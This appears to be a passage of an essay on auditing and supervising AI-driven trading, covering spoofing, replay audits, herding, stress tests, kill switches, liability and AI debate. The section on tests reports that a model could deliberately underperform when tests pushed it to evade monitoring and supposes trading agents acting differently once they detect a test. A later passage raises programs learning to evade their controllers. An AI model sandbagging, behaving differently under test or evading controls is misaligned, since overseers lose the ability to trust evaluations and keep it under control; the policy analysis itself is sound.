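Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In a settlement with the CFTC, he accepted that his orders had contributed to the imbalance, which the CFTC linked to the crash through the loss of liquidity. There are good reasons to doubt that he was the main cause. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, about five minutes before the E-mini reached its lowest point, and the court found that he had manipulated the same market on at least eleven other days, none of which is known for a similar crash. But hours of apparent selling pressure could already have driven buyers away by 2:40.

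His admission is strong evidence of what he intended, but it does not settle whether his orders contributed to the crash, because he was in no better position than anyone else to know what other traders would have done without them. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, the Los Angeles Times still reported only that his trades "may have contributed" (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

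The records were much more useful for proving misconduct than for explaining the price. To convict Sarao of spoofing, prosecutors had to show that he placed orders he meant to cancel, and 81,000 changes for 81 trades are almost enough to prove that. Prosecutors did not have to show how far the market would have fallen without him.

### Replaying a decision

Sarao's program was also easy to describe once investigators had it, because someone had written a rule that kept its orders away from the best price. A trained model's code would show how the developers trained it, but how the model trades depends on its parameters, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the code has learned little about its trading.

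If the firm has kept the exact version of the model and the inputs it received, the auditor can also rerun the model and check that it produces the recorded order. She can then change the inputs to see which ones affected the decision. Suppose the model sold at 10:14 after a fall in price and a negative headline. If it still sells when she removes the headline, but not when she removes the fall, then the fall was necessary for this sale and the headline was not. This test gives stronger evidence than asking the model for its reasons.

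Replay explains why the system placed the order, but only partly explains the price. Without that sale, other traders would have seen a different order book and might have sold themselves, or bought more. Their models belong to other firms, so an audit of one firm can't replay them. In principle, a supervisor with access to every firm's models could replay the whole market, but she would also need the exact timing of orders, since changing which of two orders arrives first can change the trades that result.

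Even replaying one firm's model is often impractical. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems which keep learning complicate traditional validation. A firm that validates such a system in January is using a different one by June, and to replay it the firm needs a saved copy from each stage. A firm that rents a language model may not be able to save a copy, because the vendor controls the parameters and may withdraw old versions.

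### What the data can show: RealPage

An auditor can examine the training data to see what a model could have learned. If the data include no period of falling prices, she has reason to worry about how the model will behave in one, although she can't tell from the data alone what it will do. The data are also the easiest place to find one kind of wrongdoing, the use of information that the firm should not have had.

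The best example is RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used confidential information from competing landlords and so weakened competition between them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. RealPage could still train its models on such data if the data were at least 12 months old, but the models could not measure local effects within a state. The company would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

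A monitor can check most of this without understanding why the software recommends $2,000 for a flat. She needs to know where each piece of data came from, how old it is and when the software uses it. A record of a lease signed three months ago should not be in the training set, whatever effect it would have had on the rents.

The settlement is less certain to make rents competitive. Calvano and colleagues' programs kept prices high using only each other's public prices, which these rules would permit, so tenants could still pay too much even after a perfect audit of the data. The rule against features that limit price cuts also covers what the software does. A monitor can test this by feeding the software a fall in demand and a rise of the same size, then comparing how far the recommended rent moves each way.

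### Tests before a system trades

EU law requires tests of this general kind for trading. Since 2018, a regulation known as RTS 6 has required investment firms to test a trading algorithm before they first use it and before any substantial update. Each year, firms must also review all their algorithmic trading and write a validation report, which internal auditors examine and senior managers approve. The review includes stress tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume from the previous six months.

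These checks are useful, but the mutual fund's 2010 program would probably have passed them, because it sold 9% of volume regardless of price, as intended. The harm came from how other programs reacted, and how their trading then increased the volume that the first program was following. A test on past data would also miss this, because recorded prices don't respond to new orders.

An auditor who examines firms one at a time can also miss herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once. Suppose ten funds each use a model that gives a false sell signal on 5% of days. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least eight funds sell by mistake on the same day is less than two in a billion. If all ten use the same model and the same data, the chance is 5%, or about one trading day a month. An auditor would find the same 5% error rate at each fund in both cases, and would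 have to compare the funds to detect the danger.

The Bank of England's market simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and the Bundesbank are meant to show when AI trading agents would behave alike and make a crisis worse, as Breeden explained in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to a committee of British MPs. The work may also look at whether developers could reduce herding by building public policy aims into the agents' goals. The MPs had asked for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable, but most of the scenarios she described concern AI investment and its economic effects, and she gave no results from the simulations.

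Such a simulation can show that herding is possible under certain conditions, for example when more than half of the agents use one model. To estimate how likely herding is in the real market, supervisors would have to know which models firms use, what instructions those models receive and how much money each one controls. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) includes the diversity of agents and their visibility to supervisors among the settings of a simplified market model. This helps identify what supervisors should measure, but Gong tests only one small part of the framework on public data and does not claim to have validated the rest.

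### When the test is not the market

A system may also behave differently because it is in a test. For example, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform when OpenAI's tests pushed it to evade monitoring. There appears to be no comparable published evidence for trading agents in use. But a language model could easily notice that the prices in a test match a year described in its training data, or that its orders never affect those prices. If it had learned that people punish risky trades in tests, it might trade more cautiously in a test than with real money.

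A more ordinary problem is that an audit can miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something harmful on one trading day in 1,000, a test of 250 days has a 78% chance of missing it. An auditor would need about 3,000 days, or twelve years of trading, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A computer can simulate 3,000 days in an afternoon, but this helps only if the simulation produces the conditions that trigger the behaviour. For Flo, Hall's imaginary program that profits from other funds' forced sales, the simulated market would have to include funds with the right selling limits.

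The auditor can reduce both problems by comparing tests with live records. She can feed an agent the inputs from a real trading day and compare its orders with those it sent that day. If they differ much, after allowing for the randomness in many language models' answers, she should distrust the test. The comparison is possible only for past days, so it can't show how the agent would behave in a kind of crisis it hasn't traded through.

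### Rules about the people in charge

Many of the duties on firms concern people and procedures more than models. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in contact with people who know the technical details. A compliance officer can meet that standard without being able to explain a single order. American bank regulators issued more demanding guidance in 2011, which called for "effective challenge" of models by informed people independent of the developers. The Bank of England's 2023 principles for banks apply to any technology but include points relevant to AI. In October 2025 the Bank discussed with banks' chief risk officers how to apply them to explainability, independent validation and continued monitoring.

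It isn't obvious how anyone can effectively challenge a model they can't follow. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues addressed this in *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which helps financial supervisors around the world. They noted that many existing rules assume firms can explain their models, but explanation methods for complex models are often inaccurate or unstable. They suggested that supervisors might let firms use a less explainable model if it performs better and the firms add other safeguards. They also considered limiting where banks may use complex models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Accepting a less explainable model because it performs better is sensible as long as someone can measure its performance, which is easy for credit card defaults but much harder for long-term valuations.

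The newest international document is a toolkit that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, published in May 2026. It is neither binding nor prescriptive (Regulation Tomorrow, *IOSCO final report*, 2026). It gives supervisors tools for examining governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping, and a separate extract to take on inspections (Mondo Visione, *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit*, 2026).

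The toolkit distinguishes four levels of human involvement, which Mondaq quotes:

| Level | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| Human in control | Recommend only; a person decides whether to use the recommendation |
| Human in the loop | Act only if a person approves |
| Human on the loop | Act unless a person disapproves |
| Human out of the loop | Act without a person |

A firm could describe an employee as "on the loop" for every order an AI agent sends, even if she can judge only a few of them. If the agent sends one order a second and she needs 30 seconds to judge each one, she can judge about 3% of them. IOSCO warns that overseers tend to rely too much on AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately. It also warns that a complex system can make it harder to find the root cause of an incident.

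An auditor can at least check whether the person approving trades makes any difference. If she approved all of the last 10,000 trades, the agent may be excellent or she may have stopped checking. To find out, the auditor could mix 20 obviously bad trades into the queue, block them from reaching the market, and count how many she rejects. This tests whether the firm describes its oversight accurately, but it doesn't explain why a price moved.

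### Brokers that do not audit

Some brokers now let private investors connect an AI agent from another company to their trading accounts. In June 2026, a group of US House Democrats wrote to the SEC chairman about this. The letter (Foster and Sherman, 2026) describes disclosures stating that the brokers do not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit these agents, and that the agents may misinterpret instructions and behave unexpectedly.

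A broker may be unable to inspect the agent's parameters, which belong to the AI company, but it receives every order and could monitor those. "Do not" therefore describes a decision about responsibility at least as much as a technical limit. It also leaves the broker with the orders, the AI company with the model, and the customer with what may be the only copy of the instructions. If an agent lost someone's savings or helped start a sell-off, an investigator would need all three to replay what it did.

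Foster and Sherman asked 13 questions, including whether the SEC had required transaction logs or limits on order size, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had studied the danger of herding. They wanted answers by 31 July. A blogger who looked for a public reply had found none by 13 August (elmerdata.ai, 2026, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*).

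### What a supervisor should ask to see

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the importance of technical opacity is "often overstated", because a company can disclose a great deal about even the most inscrutable model, including the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices. They think too much credit goes to two arguments that companies often make against disclosure, that nobody could understand their models and that rivals would copy them. They are more concerned about deliberate secrecy, which can hide a company's mistakes or its pursuit of its own interests at the public's expense.

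One proposal is to start by disclosing error rates. A lender, for example, could report how often its model wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts applicants, separately for different groups. If the pattern looked suspicious, the lender would have to justify itself or disclose more. Different audiences could receive different information, so a regulator might see details that competitors do not.

The RealPage settlement supports Cofone and Strandburg's view, since its most important terms concern data and design. But their examples are decisions about people, such as loans and job applications. Their argument is only partly convincing for market prices, because a model can make few forecasting errors and still help to push prices away from fundamental value. Secrecy is also easier to justify in trading. If rivals learned that a fund's model always sells at 97, they could sell just before it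 does. That is a reason to keep the information from rivals but not from supervisors, and Cofone and Strandburg's scheme would allow disclosure to supervisors alone. The information would help a supervisor most when she suspects a particular kind of misconduct, but it would not explain why a price moved at a particular moment.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess reached a related conclusion in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), which models a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's complex algorithm. They found that allowing only fully transparent algorithms is wasteful if complex ones predict much better and the lender's interests are not too far from the regulator's. But if the regulator allows complex algorithms, she should ask about outcomes on which the lender's interests differ from hers, such as a gap in approval rates between racial groups, rather than for explanations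 of the algorithms' average behaviour, which standard tools provide. They supported this with data on American consumer lending.

The same reasoning applies to a program like Flo. Suppose the gap between the market price and the price at which other funds must sell has no effect on Flo's orders on 249 of the year's 250 trading days, but completely determines them on the other. On average, that input would account for 0.4% of the program's behaviour and rank near the bottom of its inputs. A supervisor who asked for the ranking would learn nothing about the one day that mattered. She would do better to ask for a record of every time the program sold heavily just above other funds' selling limits, and of what it earned when it bought back.

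## Oversight that does not depend on understanding the price

By the time a supervisor obtains the records of Flo's trades, other funds have already lost money. Some tools act earlier by limiting what a program can hold, lose or send to the market, and people can use them without understanding its valuations. Hall concluded that every trading algorithm needs internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch, because firms can't make a neural network fully predictable or guarantee that it will adapt when the market changes.

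### Limits on positions and losses

A position limit caps how much of an asset a firm or program may hold. If a program may own at most 10,000 shares priced at 100, a fall of 30% would cost its owner at most 300,000, whether the program bought them because of a real insight or a corrupted data feed. Separate software can enforce the limit by rejecting any order that would push the program's holding above it.

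Ten funds that use the same model can each stay within the position limit and still hold 100,000 shares between them, which they may all try to sell on the same afternoon. A supervisor could cap their combined position only if she knew which funds used the same model.

Once a program has lost a set amount, a loss limit either stops it from buying more or makes it sell what it owns. Selling protects the owner better, as long as someone will buy near the limit, but it can set off other funds' limits. If five funds have limits at prices of 97, 95, 93, 91 and 89, and each fund's sale lowers the price by 2, a rumour that takes the price from 100 to 97 will set off all five. The first fund's sale takes the price to 95, which makes the second fund sell, and so on until the price reaches 87. The limits caused 10 of the 13 points of the fall. Hall cites flash crashes as a worrying precedent for this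 kind of selling, and fears that it could spread to programs with much larger positions.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, explain why firms rush to sell. A financial firm tries to maximise its profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and to survive on the other one. The first firm to sell gets the best price, so a firm that expects others to sell should sell first. An AI system could reach that conclusion very quickly, and Danielsson and Uthemann think a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. They also expect AI to calm markets on ordinary days, because a system that judges a fall to be temporary will buy. A long quiet period would therefore be poor evidence that the funds' loss limits are safe.

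### Capital and borrowing

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus its debts. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 92 has capital of 8, so it can survive an 8% fall in its assets, whatever caused it.

Limits on borrowing also reduce forced sales. If a fund may hold assets worth up to five times its capital, it can own 100 in shares with 20 of its own money and 80 of debt. When prices fall by 10%, its assets are worth 90 and its capital is 10, so it may hold only 50 and has to sell 40. If the limit is twice its capital, the fund needs 50 of its own money to own the same shares. The same fall leaves it with 40 in capital, so it may hold 80 and has to sell only 10. An opinion article from Advisor Perspectives in July 2026 recommends such limits partly because they would make it harder for AI agents to build dangerous positions.

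Capital depends on valuations, though. If a model values the bank's assets at 100 but they are worth only 94, the bank has capital of 2, not 8. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that some of the banks that seemed to have the most capital before 2008 failed, and they trace the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank to its use of historical values for government bonds. Those bonds at least had a market price that anyone could look up. If only a bank's own model could value its assets, a supervisor would have to verify the model's valuations before relying on the bank's capital.

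Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported that on 26 November 2026 the Bank set out plans to reduce capital requirements for lenders that focus on the British market, the same day it warned of growing global risks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes British banks as resilient and expects the capital review to support growth. That may be right, but capital protects against risks that nobody has identified, and such risks may become more common as firms adopt systems they can't fully explain.

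### Stopping the whole market

American exchanges stop trading in all shares when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall | Index level, from a close of 5,000 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,000 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

A trading halt gives people time to cancel faulty orders, check their data and decide whether to buy. In May 2010, prices in the E-mini market began to recover just after a pause of only five seconds.

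The thresholds apply regardless of why prices fall. In March 2020, the 7% rule stopped trading on four days as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic. The crash of May 2010, which reversed within minutes, did not trigger a market-wide halt because the lowest threshold was then 10%. Today's 7% threshold would probably have triggered one.

Halts can also make prices fall faster, because traders who fear being unable to sell later will sell before the threshold. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the rule. China's two thresholds were unusually close together, and its investors may have been unusually nervous. But a trading program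 can easily calculate how far the market is from a halt, so if selling early is profitable, a program could learn to do it too.

### Switching off one system

A kill switch stops a single program or firm by blocking new orders and cancelling unfilled ones. The EU's RTS 6 already requires firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once.

The case for such a switch doesn't depend on AI. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC, which also found that one attempted fix made the problem worse. Knight's staff needed to stop the software before looking for the cause, but it kept trading while they searched.

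A kill switch doesn't remove the positions a program has already built up, which at Knight were worth several billion dollars. It can also interrupt a hedge, a trade that offsets the risk of another. Suppose a fund buys bonds worth 100 million, and its program has sold only 40 million of futures against them when someone presses the switch. The fund would lose money on the other 60 million if bond prices fell. If many firms switch off at once, their bids disappear from the order book, and the next seller may get a very poor price.

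A program might also learn to evade the people who control it. Hall wants firms to test whether a model values compliance itself or only tries not to get caught. The Bank of England's November report says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control single agents and groups of them. A second switch at the broker or exchange would be safer, because the broker or exchange can refuse a program's orders even if the program's owner has lost control of it.

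### The value of a partial explanation

Limits, halts and kill switches don't require anyone to explain a price, but they stop correct trades as well as mistaken ones. Anyone using them therefore still faces the difficulty Hall describes of telling a model's error from information that people can't read.

Suppose a market falls by 7% because of a model fault on 1 day in 500 and because of real news on another 1 day in 500. If halts are meant to stop faults, a rule that halts trading after every such fall is right about half the time. A halt after real news may still help by giving buyers time to read the news, but it also prevents people from selling when they may urgently need cash.

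An added check might flag 80% of faults and 10% of real news. For example, an engineer might look for corrupted data and see whether differently built models have also lowered their valuations.

| | Faults | Real news | Total | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 50 | 450 | 89% |
| Not flagged | 100 | 450 | 550 | 18% |

If the exchange halts trading only after flagged falls, it makes 50 needless halts and misses 100 faults. That is 150 mistakes instead of 500, and nobody has to work out what the shares are worth or follow a model's reasoning.

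The check is useful only if its result can change whether the exchange halts trading. Among the falls it does not flag, real news causes 4.5 for every one caused by a fault, so halting after an unflagged fall is worthwhile only if missing a fault costs more than 4.5 times as much as a needless halt. If it costs ten times as much, the exchange should halt trading whether or not the check flags the fall.

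The same check would work poorly as a daily alarm. If there were one fault in 500 days, the check would have an 80% chance of catching it. But if it also flagged 10% of the days without a fault, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of all its alarms would be real. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a similar problem for supervisors who try to monitor every threat to the financial system, because most warnings would be false and acting on them could discourage useful risk-taking.

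It would also be hard to measure how well the check works. With 250 trading days a year, a fall of this kind would happen about once a year, and a decade would include about five faults. A check that caught four of the five could be excellent, but one that catches only half of all faults would do at least as well nearly a fifth of the time. Engineers could learn more by planting faults in simulations, and supervisors could learn more if firms reported faults that did no harm. The FCA has confirmed that its incident-reporting rules will cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has also asked for better incident reporting and more testing of models before and after release, as LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reported in November 2026.

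### When nobody can approve every order

Another possible check is to have a person approve each order. According to Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*, Breeden said in 2024 that the Bank of England should think about which decisions AI could make automatically, and where and how much a human should be in the loop.

Breeden had become more doubtful by 30 June 2026, when she told a European Central Bank forum in Sintra that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (*Agents of change*, Breeden 2026). The Bank of England had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient (Seers 2026). British MPs had criticised the Bank and the FCA in January 2026 for a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’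 to contain AI meltdowns*.

Breeden argued that authorities must now ask both whether firms use AI models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain what those models do. She raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose a design.

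One design would stop only orders from AI agents and let people keep trading. Exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents. If agents supplied most of the bids, stopping them could leave sellers with hardly anyone to sell to. Halting all trading would avoid this, but exchanges already do that after large price falls, so a new halt would need a better trigger than the size of the fall. The check in the previous example could provide one.

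Neither design would help much if every model worked properly. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that legitimate agents, acting very fast for ordinary bank customers, could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, CNA reported. Each agent might be doing what its owner wanted by moving her savings to safety before other people moved theirs.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee took up the same problem that month. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thought the use of AI agents in systemically important functions was limited so far, but wanted safeguards to grow with agents' authority and independence. In the survey the Bank and the FCA published in October, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional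 autonomy. Very few had gone further, so supervisors still have some time to develop safeguards.

Business Quarter adds that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. They can record all of this without knowing why the system traded.

### Holding the manager responsible

Hall would hold a manager responsible for any harm her trading model causes by behaving differently from its simplified explanation, because she chose a complex model when she could have used a simpler one. This gives her a reason to choose the model carefully even if she can't explain its valuations.

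For example, a complex model might earn a firm 3 million a year more than a simple one, but have a 1% chance each year of causing other people losses of 500 million. The expected harm is 5 million a year, so making the firm pay for all of it would lead the firm to choose the simple model instead of the complex one. But if the firm had only 100 million, it would go bankrupt after paying that much. Its own expected cost would then be 1 million a year, and it would still choose the complex model. Liability therefore works better when firms hold enough capital to cover the losses they might cause.

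The manager would also have to estimate that 1%, which is harder for a model she can't explain. If she is liable, she has a reason to count her uncertainty against using the model.

Liability also requires someone to show which model caused the harm, which was easy at Knight. But if 20 funds' models sell together, each manager can plausibly claim that the price would have fallen just as far without her fund, and all 20 may be right. Liability is therefore weakest against dangers that come from many models interacting.

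Legal 500 reports that the FCA holds senior managers personally responsible for AI systems and told MPs in October 2026 that it was not asking for new powers over AI. Slaughter and May says that Breeden's 2024 speech hinted at practical guidance on what "reasonable steps" senior managers should take. Such guidance could help honest managers, but if it were too precise, a manager might complete every listed step and stop asking whether the model was safe.

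Responsibility is also harder to assign when several companies build one agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU's AI Act is designed for stable systems and clear roles for the people who build and use them. But an agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third company's instructions. They also find that occasional monitoring does not equip regulators to oversee agents effectively or intervene when necessary. Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk, and many agents are not. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

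### What a valuer's signature adds

Professional valuation rules already require human judgement. Under the International Valuation Standards in force since January 2025, a model's output does not count as a compliant valuation unless a valuer has applied professional judgement. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has had a separate standard on AI since March 2026. When AI materially affects their work, surveyors must assess whether its output is reliable and record their reasons, and a qualified surveyor must take responsibility for it.

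A signature adds a real check if the valuer knows something the model doesn't. Suppose a model values a house at £400,000, but a surveyor visits, finds damp in the cellar and reduces the valuation to £360,000. She has found a good reason to reject the model's figure without explaining how the model reached it. She can't visit 3,000 houses a month, but the RICS standard lets firms check random samples when there are large numbers of outputs. If 2% of the valuations are badly wrong, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance.

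Sampling works only if the valuer can recognise a bad valuation. If her own estimates of a private company are usually within 15% of the eventual sale price, she can catch a model that is 50% too high, but she has no good grounds to reject one that is 5% too high. A firm could also ask her to write down her own figure before she sees the model's. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the model's weights was no longer a disadvantage when people recorded their own estimates first.

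If the valuer has no information or method of her own, her signature may do little except provide someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she takes the blame for a system she could hardly control. The threat of blame can still be useful if she is free to refuse to sign. She might decline to sign valuations of castles, for example, because the model was trained on too few of them. But if her employer expects her to sign every valuation within two minutes, she can't use that freedom, and the client pays for a check she didn't make.

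### Supervisors' own AI

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that each supervisory authority build its own AI engine, train it on public and confidential data, and connect it directly to the engines of private firms and other authorities. They argue that the authorities are losing an arms race with private firms, which spend several orders of magnitude more on AI.

The authority could then run stress tests as a conversation between machines. It would ask each firm's engine what it would do in a given crisis, combine the answers, and ask again with the effects of those answers included. If share prices fell by 5%, the firms might say they would sell enough to push prices down by another 3%. Told about that further fall, they might sell enough to cause another 1.8%, then 1.08%, and so on. If each step is 60% of the one before, the total fall is

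5%/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5%

At 80% the total would be 25%, and at 100% or more the selling would never stop. The authority could discover this danger without knowing why any engine was selling. A firm that tested only its own model could not.

The test depends on the engines' answers matching how they would really behave. Danielsson and Uthemann concede that firms would find new ways to game the test. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. If cautious answers lead to lighter supervision, firms will prefer engines that give cautious answers. Even an honest firm may not know how it would act in a crisis, when its circumstances and staff may be different.

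AI engines also have few crises to learn from, since a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last. Danielsson and Uthemann expect an AI engine to be most likely to misjudge the situation when its decisions matter most, whether it belongs to a supervisor or a private firm. The authority could also make a crisis worse by sending every firm the same alarming forecast, since each would then have a reason to sell before the others.

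Breeden also wants central banks to use AI to monitor risks, possibly with a "digital twin" of the financial system that simulates how its participants interact. A simulation would be less intrusive than direct links to firms' engines, but the simulated firms might behave differently from the real ones.

Using AI to supervise AI seems to move the problem of trust to another machine, because a person who can't understand Val probably can't understand a supervisor's engine either. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small case of one AI overseeing another at Anthropic, which let its model Claude run an office vending machine and set the prices. Claude lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic tried again with better models and tools, and added a second AI agent as "CEO". The shop did much better in Anthropic's offices,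 but that record was little protection against new customers at the Wall Street Journal, where the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

### Letting models argue

Checking a valuation can be much easier than producing one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei built on this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), proposing that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may be able to choose the better answer without finding it herself.

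Suppose two models give different totals for the annual rent a property company collects from 1,024 leases. A judge asks each for separate totals for the first 512 leases and the last 512. The models' totals must differ for at least one half, so she splits that half and asks again. After ten rounds, they differ on a single lease, which she can read. If one model has been honest throughout, the lease will show that the other was wrong. But if both misread the same lease in the same way, their figures for it will match and the judge won't find the mistake.

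Experiments with language models give some support to the idea. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate the answers to questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judges knew to be genuine. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

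Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate generally worked better than hearing from a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics, the results were mixed.

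A debate about a company's accounts resembles the more successful experiments, because the debaters can point the judge to a contract or a bank statement. If one model values a bond at 96 and another at 88, the second might point to a clause that lets the borrower delay its payments. The judge can read that clause even if she could not have found it herself among 10,000 pages.

In a debate about next month's price, the judge has fewer facts to look up but can check the models' past forecasts. Debates about the distant future are even harder to judge. Two models could show the judge that they value a share differently only because they expect its payments to grow at different rates forever, but they could not show which rate is right.
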